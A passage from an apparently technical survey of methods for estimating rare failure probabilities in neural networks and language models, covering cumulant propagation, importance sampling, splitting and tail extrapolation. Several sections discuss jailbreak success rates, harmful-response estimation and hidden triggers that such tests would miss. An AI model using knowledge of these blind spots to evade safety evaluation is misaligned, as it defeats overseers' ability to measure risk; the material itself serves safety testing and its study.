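Ideally we would prove that the conditions are independent, but such proofs are rarely feasible for complicated systems. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose that if we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we should by default estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated this rule in a 2012 blog post, so they don't present it as new. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations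 for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), lists Tao's post as perhaps the closest earlier work on formalising this kind of estimate.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes x and x + 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. All known corrections raise this by about 30%, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. The corrected estimate appears to agree with the data, although it is extremely hard to prove. But assuming independence also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

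Christiano and colleagues use this to separate two sources of uncertainty, chance and defeasibility. The argument predicts about one twin-prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but chance could easily produce none or several. Defeasibility is the possibility that someone later notices a connection that overturns the estimate. The probabilities from such an argument cover only chance. In the x + 1 case, the argument assigned probability 1 to the false conclusion that there are infinitely many pairs. Christiano and colleagues accept this and write that the estimates "need not be calibrated". This is a serious concession for rare failures, because an overlooked connection between two conditions could make a failure much more common than predicted.

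Boolean circuits are a simple model of the problem for networks. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is a fair coin flip, each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4. Treating the inner gates as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the whole circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because both gates use x₂. An estimator that also tracked the correlation between the inner gates would get the right answer. In general, tracking more correlations improves accuracy but takes more computation.

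The potential gain is largest for tiny probabilities. Sampling needs about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², but for many circuits, analyzing the structure can do so in exponentially less time.

There were two obstacles to turning this into a general method. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sensible estimator should have, such as linearity and respect for proofs, and knew of no estimator with all six. They also showed that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof moved the estimate away from it. Someone who chooses which true facts to reveal can usually mislead the estimator.

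### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* turned the center's position into a testable standard. Sampling with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator that achieves this error in about the same time by calculating from the weights, if it is also given a short explanation of the network's structure.

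The explanation is necessary because an estimator can have the weights and still be unable to use them. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling works equally well on a deliberately scrambled circuit, whereas proving something about the circuit's behaviour requires unscrambling it. The Alignment Research Center limits the explanation to roughly the size of the network. The estimator has to be able to use the explanation, but people aren't expected to understand it.

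The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The final version closes it by giving the network a second input, a random context c. The estimator must predict the average output for a given c, the error is averaged over c, and the explanation cannot depend on c. Another version includes a way to find the explanation, using an algorithm that follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in time proportional to the training time.

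The center believes the principle because a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple independence argument predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different gates share inputs, which the explanation can include. Another is that only ten of the input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a 1. The explanation then identifies the ten bits, and the estimator checks the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it uses 50% for the rest and does slightly better than sampling. The center claims only to match sampling in general because of cases like this, where the answer depends on many effectively random computations.

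The center distinguishes methods by how they draw conclusions, so the checking in this example does not count as sampling. Suppose an estimator starts with an argument that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs it is then run on. A sampling method would return 1. A mechanistic estimator (the center's term for one that reasons from the weights) should return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results give no structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. The center says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a fully precise conjecture.

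For rare failures, the principle guarantees very little by itself. When the output is 0 or 1 and the failure probability p is small, the variance is about p, so the permitted squared error is about p/N for N runs. An estimator that always returns zero has squared error p², which is smaller than p/N whenever p is below 1/N. The accuracy requirement is therefore trivial in the range where naive sampling fails. The center is relying on a stronger expectation, that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do substantially better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks.

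So far the center has mainly worked on problems with random parameters, which have no structure to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several of these problems, including estimating the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of all k random planes through the origin and the number of solutions to a random logic formula. The result closest to the failure-probability problem concerns random neural networks.

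### How cumulant propagation works

That result comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues at the center. (The Wu of Wu and Hilton is Gabriel Wu.) The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs. The network has n neurons in every layer, and its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Each input consists of n independent standard normal numbers.

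Cumulant propagation carries a summary of the activations' distribution from layer to layer without ever running the network. Hilton and colleagues describe the general pattern as alternating between deducing the next summary exactly and dropping the parts that matter least relative to the computation they require.

The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are covariances. A cumulant of order k measures how k activations vary together beyond what the lower orders account for. The definition is recursive. For two variables it is

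E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

and for more variables, the average of the product is a sum over every way of dividing them into groups, with each group contributing its cumulant. The joint cumulants of independent variables are zero, so setting an unknown cumulant to zero extends the presumption of independence to any number of variables. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above second order is zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

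Cumulants are easy to propagate through the linear part of a layer because they are linear in each argument. If the incoming activations have mean vector m and covariance matrix S, then multiplying by the weight matrix W gives mean Wm and covariance WSWᵀ. For third-order cumulants, the same rule applies W once to each of the three indices. This step is exact but computationally intensive, taking about nʳ⁺¹ operations for cumulants of order r.

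The activation function φ is nonlinear, so it requires an approximation. The algorithm expands φ in Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are orthogonal under the standard normal distribution. It rescales them to match each neuron's own mean and variance. Cutting the expansion short gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree, in mean squared error, for a Gaussian input. The kth coefficient aₖ is the average of the kth derivative of φ. If the inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ to two neurons are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of their outputs is

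Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

For inputs that are not Gaussian, a longer formula adds terms that contain the higher cumulants.

The algorithm keeps cumulants only up to some order K. This works because each neuron's input is a sum of many activations with unstructured weights, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when the network's width n is large. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the cumulant of r different neurons is typically about n^(−(r−1)/2) in size. Covariances between different neurons shrink like 1/√n, third-order cumulants like 1/n, and fourth-order ones like 1/n^1.5. Dropping the cumulants above order K should leave a squared error of about 1/nᴷ.

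Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once break this rule. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Its powers in the series above don't shrink either, so cutting the series short leaves an error that remains at any width. The algorithm avoids this by also expanding powers of φ. For example, it computes a neuron's output variance from the averages of φ² and φ, which are one-dimensional integrals with exact formulas for common activation functions. When K is odd, some cumulants of order K + 1 with paired indices are also too large to ignore, so the algorithm tracks their sum as one extra number. In an experiment without these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

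### A small layer by hand

For K = 2, the algorithm tracks only means and covariances. Suppose the linear step gives neuron i the mean μᵢ and the covariances Σᵢⱼ. Let Yᵢ be a normal variable with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ, and let cᵢ be the average slope of φ at Yᵢ. After the activation function, the algorithm uses

meanᵢ = E[φ(Yᵢ)]

varianceᵢ = E[φ(Yᵢ)²] − E[φ(Yᵢ)]²

covarianceᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ, for i ≠ j

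The last line is the first term of the series.

In one example, two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal inputs. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the two outputs.

1. In the linear step, z₁ and z₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
2. The average of a ReLU over a standard normal input is 1/√(2π) = 0.399, and its average square is 0.5. Each output therefore has variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
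3. The ReLU has slope 1 half the time and slope 0 the other half, so the average slope is 0.5. The covariance of the outputs is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.
4. The score has mean 0.399 + 0.399 = 0.798 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.98.

The mean is exact, as it always is with one hidden layer. The covariance is approximate. Its true value is 0.180, and adding the second term of the series would remove most of the error. That term matters less in wide networks. At width 256, a typical covariance is about 1/16, and the second term is only 2% of the first. The variances show the repeated-index problem in its simplest form, because using only the first term for them would have given 0.25 instead of 0.341, an error of 27% at any width.

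To get a failure probability, we treat the threshold as one more activation function, which returns 1 if the score is above u and 0 otherwise. With K = 2, the estimate is the tail probability of a normal distribution. With K = 3, the algorithm adds a term for skewness. If the score has mean μ, standard deviation σ and third cumulant κ₃, and t = (u − μ)/σ, this term is κ₃(t² − 1)/(6σ³) times the standard normal density at t. In this example κ₃ is 1.66. The table uses exact cumulants, so all the error comes from leaving out higher-order terms.

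| Threshold | True failure probability | Mean and variance only | With the third cumulant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

At a threshold of 3, adding the third cumulant reduces a threefold error to about 12%. At 6, it improves the estimate by a factor of 35, but the result is still more than 60 times too low. The extra term is proportional to the normal density, which falls much faster than the true tail far from the mean. A sum of two ReLUs is far from Gaussian, so this is a hard case. In a wide random network the score is much closer to Gaussian, so the estimate holds further from the mean but still eventually breaks down.

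### Theorems and scaling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues compare cumulant propagation with sampling at the same mean squared error, averaged over random weights. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes 1/ε² runs and time proportional to n²/ε². They prove that the basic cumulant propagation algorithm matches this time up to a constant factor. A version that stores the larger cumulant tensors in factorised form takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, as long as ε² is at most about 1/n².

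The theorems assume that the depth stays fixed while the width n grows, and that the required error shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. They also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to cover it. The researchers also conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth, so the method's advantage should disappear in networks that are deep relative to their width. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

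The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They measured error against reference values from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs, and compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse. In wide networks, the error fell with width as the theory predicts, even though the theorems don't cover ReLU.

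Part of the gain might have come from avoiding the clumps in random samples, which O'Hagan objected to. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs evenly. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

### The rare-event test

A network's average output is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare failure. To test estimates of rare failures, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding the threshold. They ran the factorised algorithm with K = 3 on 205 random networks and grouped the results by the size of the true probability.

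The algorithm used about as many FLOPs as naive sampling with N = 5,695 runs. At probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, about 100 times lower than 1/N, its relative error was under 30%. Naive sampling with the same number of FLOPs would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and would need about 6 million runs, 1,100 times as many, to reach 30%. These networks have 256 inputs, while the structural-engineering problems on which Bect and colleagues tested their Gaussian process had at most six.

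For probabilities below 1/N, the methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

| Method | How it produces the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Cumulant propagation | Calculates the score's first three cumulants from the weights |
| Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | Estimates the same three cumulants from runs of the network |
| Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | Estimates the mean and variance from runs and uses the normal tail |
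| Zero | Always returns 0, for a relative error of 100% |
| Naive sampling | Counts failures |

The ranking suggests that the weights helped mainly by giving an accurate measure of how the score departs from a Gaussian. Gaussian extrapolation, which resembles one of the activation-extrapolation methods that Wu and Hilton tested on language models, performed about the same whether the mean and variance came from sampling or from the weights. Most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants, as in the two-neuron example. Cumulant extrapolation includes the third cumulant, but estimates it from a few thousand runs, which is less accurate than calculating it from the weights.

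The 30% figure compares the root mean squared error across a group of networks with the root mean square of their probabilities, so the networks with the largest probabilities count most, and the relative error for a single network can be larger. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithm "sometimes" achieves an error below 30%. The algorithm outperformed the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. At sufficiently small probabilities, no method did significantly better than always returning zero.

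The test also covers only one kind of rare event, in which a nearly Gaussian score lands far out in its tail. It doesn't cover failures caused by a hidden trigger. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that raises the score by 10. The trigger adds about 10⁻⁸ to the score's mean, 10⁻⁷ to its variance and 10⁻⁶ to its third cumulant. Even if an algorithm calculated all three perfectly, changes that small would barely affect its estimate of the failure probability, although the trigger might cause nearly every failure.

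### A point estimate with an implicit prior

Unlike the methods of probabilistic numerics, cumulant propagation returns a single number with no posterior. Its theorems still have a Bayesian interpretation. They bound the average error over weights drawn from a stated normal distribution, which serves as a prior. This prior specifies which networks are typical, and the algorithm drops the terms that are small for those networks.

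Like Sul'din's work on the trapezoidal rule, cumulant propagation produces a single number, not a whole distribution as Larkin's later work did. Sul'din also proved that his rule had the smallest average error. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the error of their estimate, so there is no reason to think it equals the posterior mean under this prior.

The same random weights could also justify a more conventional prior. As their paper notes, earlier researchers showed that an infinitely wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process. A tester who knew only how the weights were distributed could adopt that process as a prior, run the network on some inputs, and apply Bayesian quadrature. The tester would then be using each run to draw conclusions about similar inputs, which is the kind of inductive step the center wants to avoid. Cumulant propagation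 uses the actual weights, so the function is fully known. The only uncertainty is about the result of a calculation too long to carry out exactly, which is the kind of uncertainty Hennig and colleagues describe.

The average error provides a rough error bar. If the root mean squared error over a group of random networks is 30% of their typical probability, then by Chebyshev's inequality the error exceeds 90% of that probability in at most one network in nine. However, this bound applies to the group and doesn't show when a particular network is unusual. It also doesn't account for defeasibility, since structure that random weights almost never contain could make the estimate wrong by any factor.

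Training creates structure of this kind, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that specific higher-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained network. One of its ideas is to give the estimator a more structured distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. In Bayesian terms, this would mean replacing a prior that no longer fits the network.

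## The case for steering samples towards the failure

A Gaussian-process estimate depends on a prior over the score, and cumulant propagation depends on the weights resembling random draws. Advocates of steered sampling want a method that avoids such assumptions and needs far fewer runs than naive sampling.

### The importance-sampling identity

Let d(x) be the density of input x under the input distribution, and let C(x) be 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different density q. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

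p = ∫ C(x) d(x) dx = ∫ C(x) w(x) q(x) dx, where w(x) = d(x)/q(x).

The last integral is the average of C(x)w(x) over inputs drawn from q. The tester therefore draws N inputs from q, adds up the weights w of those that fail, and divides by N. Over repeated experiments, this estimate averages exactly p. The derivation uses no property of C, so it holds for smooth functions, jagged ones, and networks with hidden triggers. It requires only that q be positive wherever a failure is possible. O'Hagan was right that the estimate depends on how the tester drew the points, but that dependence also makes a prior unnecessary.

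The choice of q affects the variance. For a single draw, the variance is the average of C(x)w(x)² under q, minus p². Since q(x)w(x) = d(x), that average equals the integral of C(x)w(x)d(x), which is p times w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of a failing input when failures occur in their original proportions. Dividing by p² and by the number of draws gives

relative variance = (w̄/p − 1)/N.

In naive sampling every weight is 1, and the formula reduces to (1/p − 1)/N. If q produced only failures, in their original proportions, every weight would equal p and the variance would be zero. This ideal sampler, mentioned earlier, is impractical, so the aim is to bring w̄ as close to p as possible.

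In the earlier example, a standard normal input fails above 4, with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If q is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, about half the draws fail, each with weight exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.0003 at x = 4 and falls quickly beyond it. The ratio w̄/p is then 5.5, so reaching 10% error takes about 450 runs, compared with 3 million for naive sampling. A tester using a straight-line prior needed only two runs, but got a badly wrong answer when the function had a bend. Importance sampling would still be unbiased in that case.

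### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires a density q that already produces failures. Multilevel splitting, like the closely related subset simulation, needs only the original distribution and a series of rising score thresholds. The failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of passing each threshold, given that the input passed the one before. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶, for example, can be split into six conditional probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate.

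To see how the error accumulates, suppose the tester has n independent inputs at every level. The observed fraction that passes has relative variance (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n. For a product of independent estimates, the relative variances approximately add, so six levels give 54/n. A relative error of 10% needs a relative variance of 0.01, which means 5,400 inputs per level and 32,400 in total. (The tester doesn't need to rerun the inputs that passed the previous level, which reduces the total to the 29,700 quoted earlier for subset simulation.)

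With m levels, the relative error is about 3√(m/n), so it grows with the square root of the number of levels:

| Failure probability | Levels | Relative error with 5,400 inputs per level | Total inputs for 10% error | Naive runs for 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 7% | 8,100 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 10% | 32,400 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 12% | 72,900 | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 14% | 129,600 | 10¹⁴ |

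According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), for a given number of levels the variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. As the number of levels grows, the relative variance falls towards ln(1/p)/n. For p = 10⁻⁶ this limit is 13.8/n, about a quarter of the relative variance with six levels, although the extra levels require more runs.

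The product is an unbiased estimate when the thresholds are fixed in advance, as *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains. Testers rarely know good thresholds beforehand, so most set each one from the current population. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows that, for large populations, these adaptive thresholds give the same variance as optimally placed fixed ones. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset prove in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that a version that discards the k lowest-scoring inputs at each step is unbiased for every k.

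The proof for splitting assumes that the algorithm can draw fresh, independent inputs from those above the current threshold. Real algorithms instead copy the surviving inputs and move the copies, which stay correlated unless they move far enough. This makes the guarantee weaker in practice than the one for importance sampling, which needs only exact weights.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model that samples its tokens at random has two failure probabilities: the probability r(x) that its response to a fixed prompt x is bad, and the average of r(x) over the input distribution. Wu and Hilton's importance samplers and Parulekar and Liu's splitting method deal with rare prompts. Most recent work on steered sampling instead estimates r(x) for one prompt at a time, where the tester can calculate the weights from the models' token probabilities.

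The value of r(x) for one prompt can be a very poor estimate of the average over prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated r(x) for harmful requests and for 25 ordinary rewordings of each. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 with the worst rewording. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has r(x) = 0.28 and all the others have 10⁻⁷. The average is then 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the rare prompts. A tester who measured r(x) perfectly on 1,000 random prompts would have a 90% chance of including none of the rare ones and reporting an average of 10⁻⁷.

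### Tests on language models

Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

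To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they altered each model to produce harmful responses more often, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but these are less like the original model's failures, so the weights vary more. They chose the strength and other settings using a tenth of the requests. The estimates generally agreed with those from naive sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 naive samples contain no failures 95% of the time.

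However, the reference values came from 10,000 naive samples per request. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁴, that many samples will contain one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance they will contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison, so it barely tests accuracy below 10⁻⁴. The pipeline also produced estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too small to check by counting failures in naive samples.

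A later comparison found much smaller savings. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting as the model writes. The method generates many responses in parallel, pauses at fixed points, and groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. Each group then receives about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight equally. The original model generates all the text, and the paper proves that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed.

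The method was tested on toxic continuations that TinyStories-33M, a small language model, generated for a children's story. About a million naive samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, based on around 13 failures. Each method then had 14,336 samples per run, in which naive sampling would produce 0.18 failures on average. With the best grouping, the average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference, but single runs were typically off by about 160%. This grouping needed roughly half as many samples as naive sampling for the same accuracy. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero, and the method needed over five times as many samples as naive sampling.

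By the same formula, the reported spread of Angell and colleagues' method suggests that it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as naive sampling on this task. Forty runs are too few to measure that ratio well, because a few large weights can dominate the spread. Still, the result shows that an unbiased method doesn't always save samples, because the saving depends on how well the steering suits the task.

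Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, aimed to estimate a score's whole distribution, including both tails. They used 100-token continuations of one fixed prompt, generated by TinyStories-8M. One of their scores was a readability index based on word and sentence length. Very hard-to-read text was the unwanted output, since the model was trained on children's stories.

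They sampled continuations with probability proportional to the original probability times an exponential function of the score. To do this, they cut a continuation at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that produces these probabilities in the long run. They repeated this while gradually strengthening the preference for extreme scores, then combined all the samples with 200,000 ordinary ones and reweighted them.

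With about 400 million tokens for each approach, steered sampling reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and gave much narrower relative confidence intervals in the tails. But doubling the length of the runs changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The guarantee for steered sampling holds only in the limit of long runs, so it is weaker than exact unbiasedness.

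Unlike calculation from the weights, the method also produced examples of the rare outputs. Many of the least readable continuations repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned this text a high probability although nothing like it appeared in its training data. But the method needs a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues note that if a property is zero almost everywhere, the tester has to construct a smoother substitute.

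*SCARCE* constructs a score from a network's internal representations by measuring how close an input's representation lies to those of known failures. It then uses this score in subset simulation with a probability of 0.1 per level. In a test on images of handwritten digits with random perturbations, its average absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional version of subset simulation, which overestimated the failure probability by a factor of 2.4. However, the failure probability was about 0.004, high enough that naive sampling would reach 10% error with about 25,000 runs.

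The second test, on jailbreaks, assumed that a small fraction η of users are attackers and that everyone else causes almost no failures. The failure probability is then η times the attackers' success rate. The average error was 2.6% for η between 0.001 and 0.1, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so the failures were rare only because of the assumed η. A tester could measure the success rate with a few thousand naive runs and multiply by η.

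The learned score also identifies jailbreaks imperfectly, so the estimate includes a correction factor calculated from labelled examples. For a different style of attack, the old correction factor gave an error of about 42%, and refitting reduced the error to 2.9%. The tester therefore needs labelled failures of each new kind, which may be hard to get for the rarest kinds.

### Extrapolating from frequent failures

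Some researchers measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. This takes few samples, but the estimate is no longer unbiased, and it again depends on an assumption, much like a prior, about the shape of the trend.

Jones and colleagues measure r(x) on a few hundred prompts and extrapolate to the largest value among many more. They transform each probability into −ln(−ln r) and plot the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above each value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail approaches one of three shapes. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the plot becomes a straight line, and fit that line to the ten largest values.

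For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have r(x) of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. Then −ln r falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln r falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have r(x) of about 0.05, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.13.

A test of this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the prompts.

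Jones and colleagues assumed that evaluation prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Extrapolating along the straight line also works only if the ten worst observed prompts resemble the worse ones that nobody has seen. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, almost certainly none of the ten worst prompts in a sample of 1,000 will contain it.

The method needs r(x) for every evaluation prompt. To save compute, Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword instead. Angell and colleagues replaced that probability with their importance-sampling estimates of r(x). They estimated r(x) for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to predict how bad the worst of the remaining requests would be. The predictions agreed well with what they found.

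Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate across models instead, for one prompt at a time. They blend the original model with a less safe version of it and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They found that once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as the proportion of the original model rises. So if the rate is 10⁻¹ with 60% of the original model and 10⁻² with 70%, extending the line gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵ for the original model.

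Pernice and Aranguri tested this method on Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model, using prompts that had produced no compliance in 100 rollouts. The task was to identify which of these prompts would produce at least one compliant response in 100,000 rollouts. The method matched naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it outperformed importance sampling. However, the test measures how well the method ranks prompts, and the ranking would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low. Pernice and Aranguri also caution that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings.

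### Underestimates with no warning

The main objection to steered sampling is that it can miss a whole region of failures and still give a small error estimate. In the importance-sampling example, if the network also fails when the input is below −3, the true failure probability is 0.00138. The sampling density is still centred on 4, so only about one draw in 800 billion falls below −3. A tester with 450 runs would almost certainly report a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a 10% error, when the true probability is 44 times higher.

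The estimate is still unbiased. A draw below −3 would have a weight of nearly 500 million or more, and such draws would bring the average over all possible experiments up to the correct value, but in practice no tester will see one. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. As failures become rarer, the true relative error of such a sampler grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the samples very probably grows only polynomially.

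They also demonstrated the problem on a two-dimensional example with two failure regions and probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. An importance sampler that used a single normal distribution found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Splitting can lose a region when the inputs leading to it score poorly at an early level, because the algorithm discards those inputs and the surviving copies may never reach the region.

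Changing the definition of failure can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues drew samples for a strict definition of a toxic story and reused them for a broader one. Angell and colleagues' method, which had steered towards the strict definition, then gave an estimate 58% too low. The weighted-ensemble estimates with the best groupings were within about 2%, because that method had sampled from the original model throughout.

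A partial remedy is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. If half of them come from there, no weight can exceed 2, and the error can't be much worse than that of naive sampling with half the runs. In the example above, 500 ordinary draws would have about a 50% chance of revealing the second region. But they would almost never reveal a region with probability 10⁻⁸, so this protects only against failures that naive sampling could find anyway. (Angell and colleagues also mix in the original model, but they do so at each token, so the limit on the weights becomes looser as the response gets longer.)

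Arief and colleagues' own answer, Deep-PrAE, gives an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. It assumes that failures are monotone, meaning that if an input fails, any input at least as large in every coordinate also fails. Every safe input then proves that a whole box of inputs is safe. For example, if (3, 2) is safe, so is every point between it and the origin. The method has four steps:

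1. Run any rare-event sampler and label its inputs as safe or failing.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups, then adjust its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the proven boxes. The remaining region must contain every failure.
3. Search that region for all its dominating points, each of which is the most likely input in its part of the region.
4. Estimate the region's probability by importance sampling from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

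The initial sampler can miss failures without invalidating the bound, because the method counts every input not proven safe as a possible failure. A poor initial sample or a weak classifier only makes the bound looser. In the two-dimensional example, the bounds always contained the true value, even though the initial samples came from the importance sampler that had missed a region. Arief and colleagues also estimated the probability that a self-driving car hits the car in front, using a simulation with 15 random inputs. The true probability was unknown, but other samplers gave higher estimates, which suggested that the estimates from the single normal distribution and from splitting were again too low.

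Under SCARCE's assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that its estimate is more than 20 times too high. The guarantee does not limit how far too low the estimate can be, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

If the tester has the weights, they can search for the dominating points directly. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions of the input space. An optimiser finds the most likely failing input, excludes the half-space beyond it, and repeats until no failures remain. The paper proves that the resulting importance sampler's relative error doesn't grow exponentially as failures become rarer, and the method doesn't assume monotonicity. It combines the two rival approaches by using the weights to decide where to sample and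 the samples to estimate the failure probability.

Both guarantees assume normally distributed inputs, although the researchers expect the guarantees to extend to mixtures of normal distributions. Neither applies directly to a language model's prompts, which are discrete and have no natural order from mild to extreme.

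## Do fitted distributions predict the tails of trained language models?

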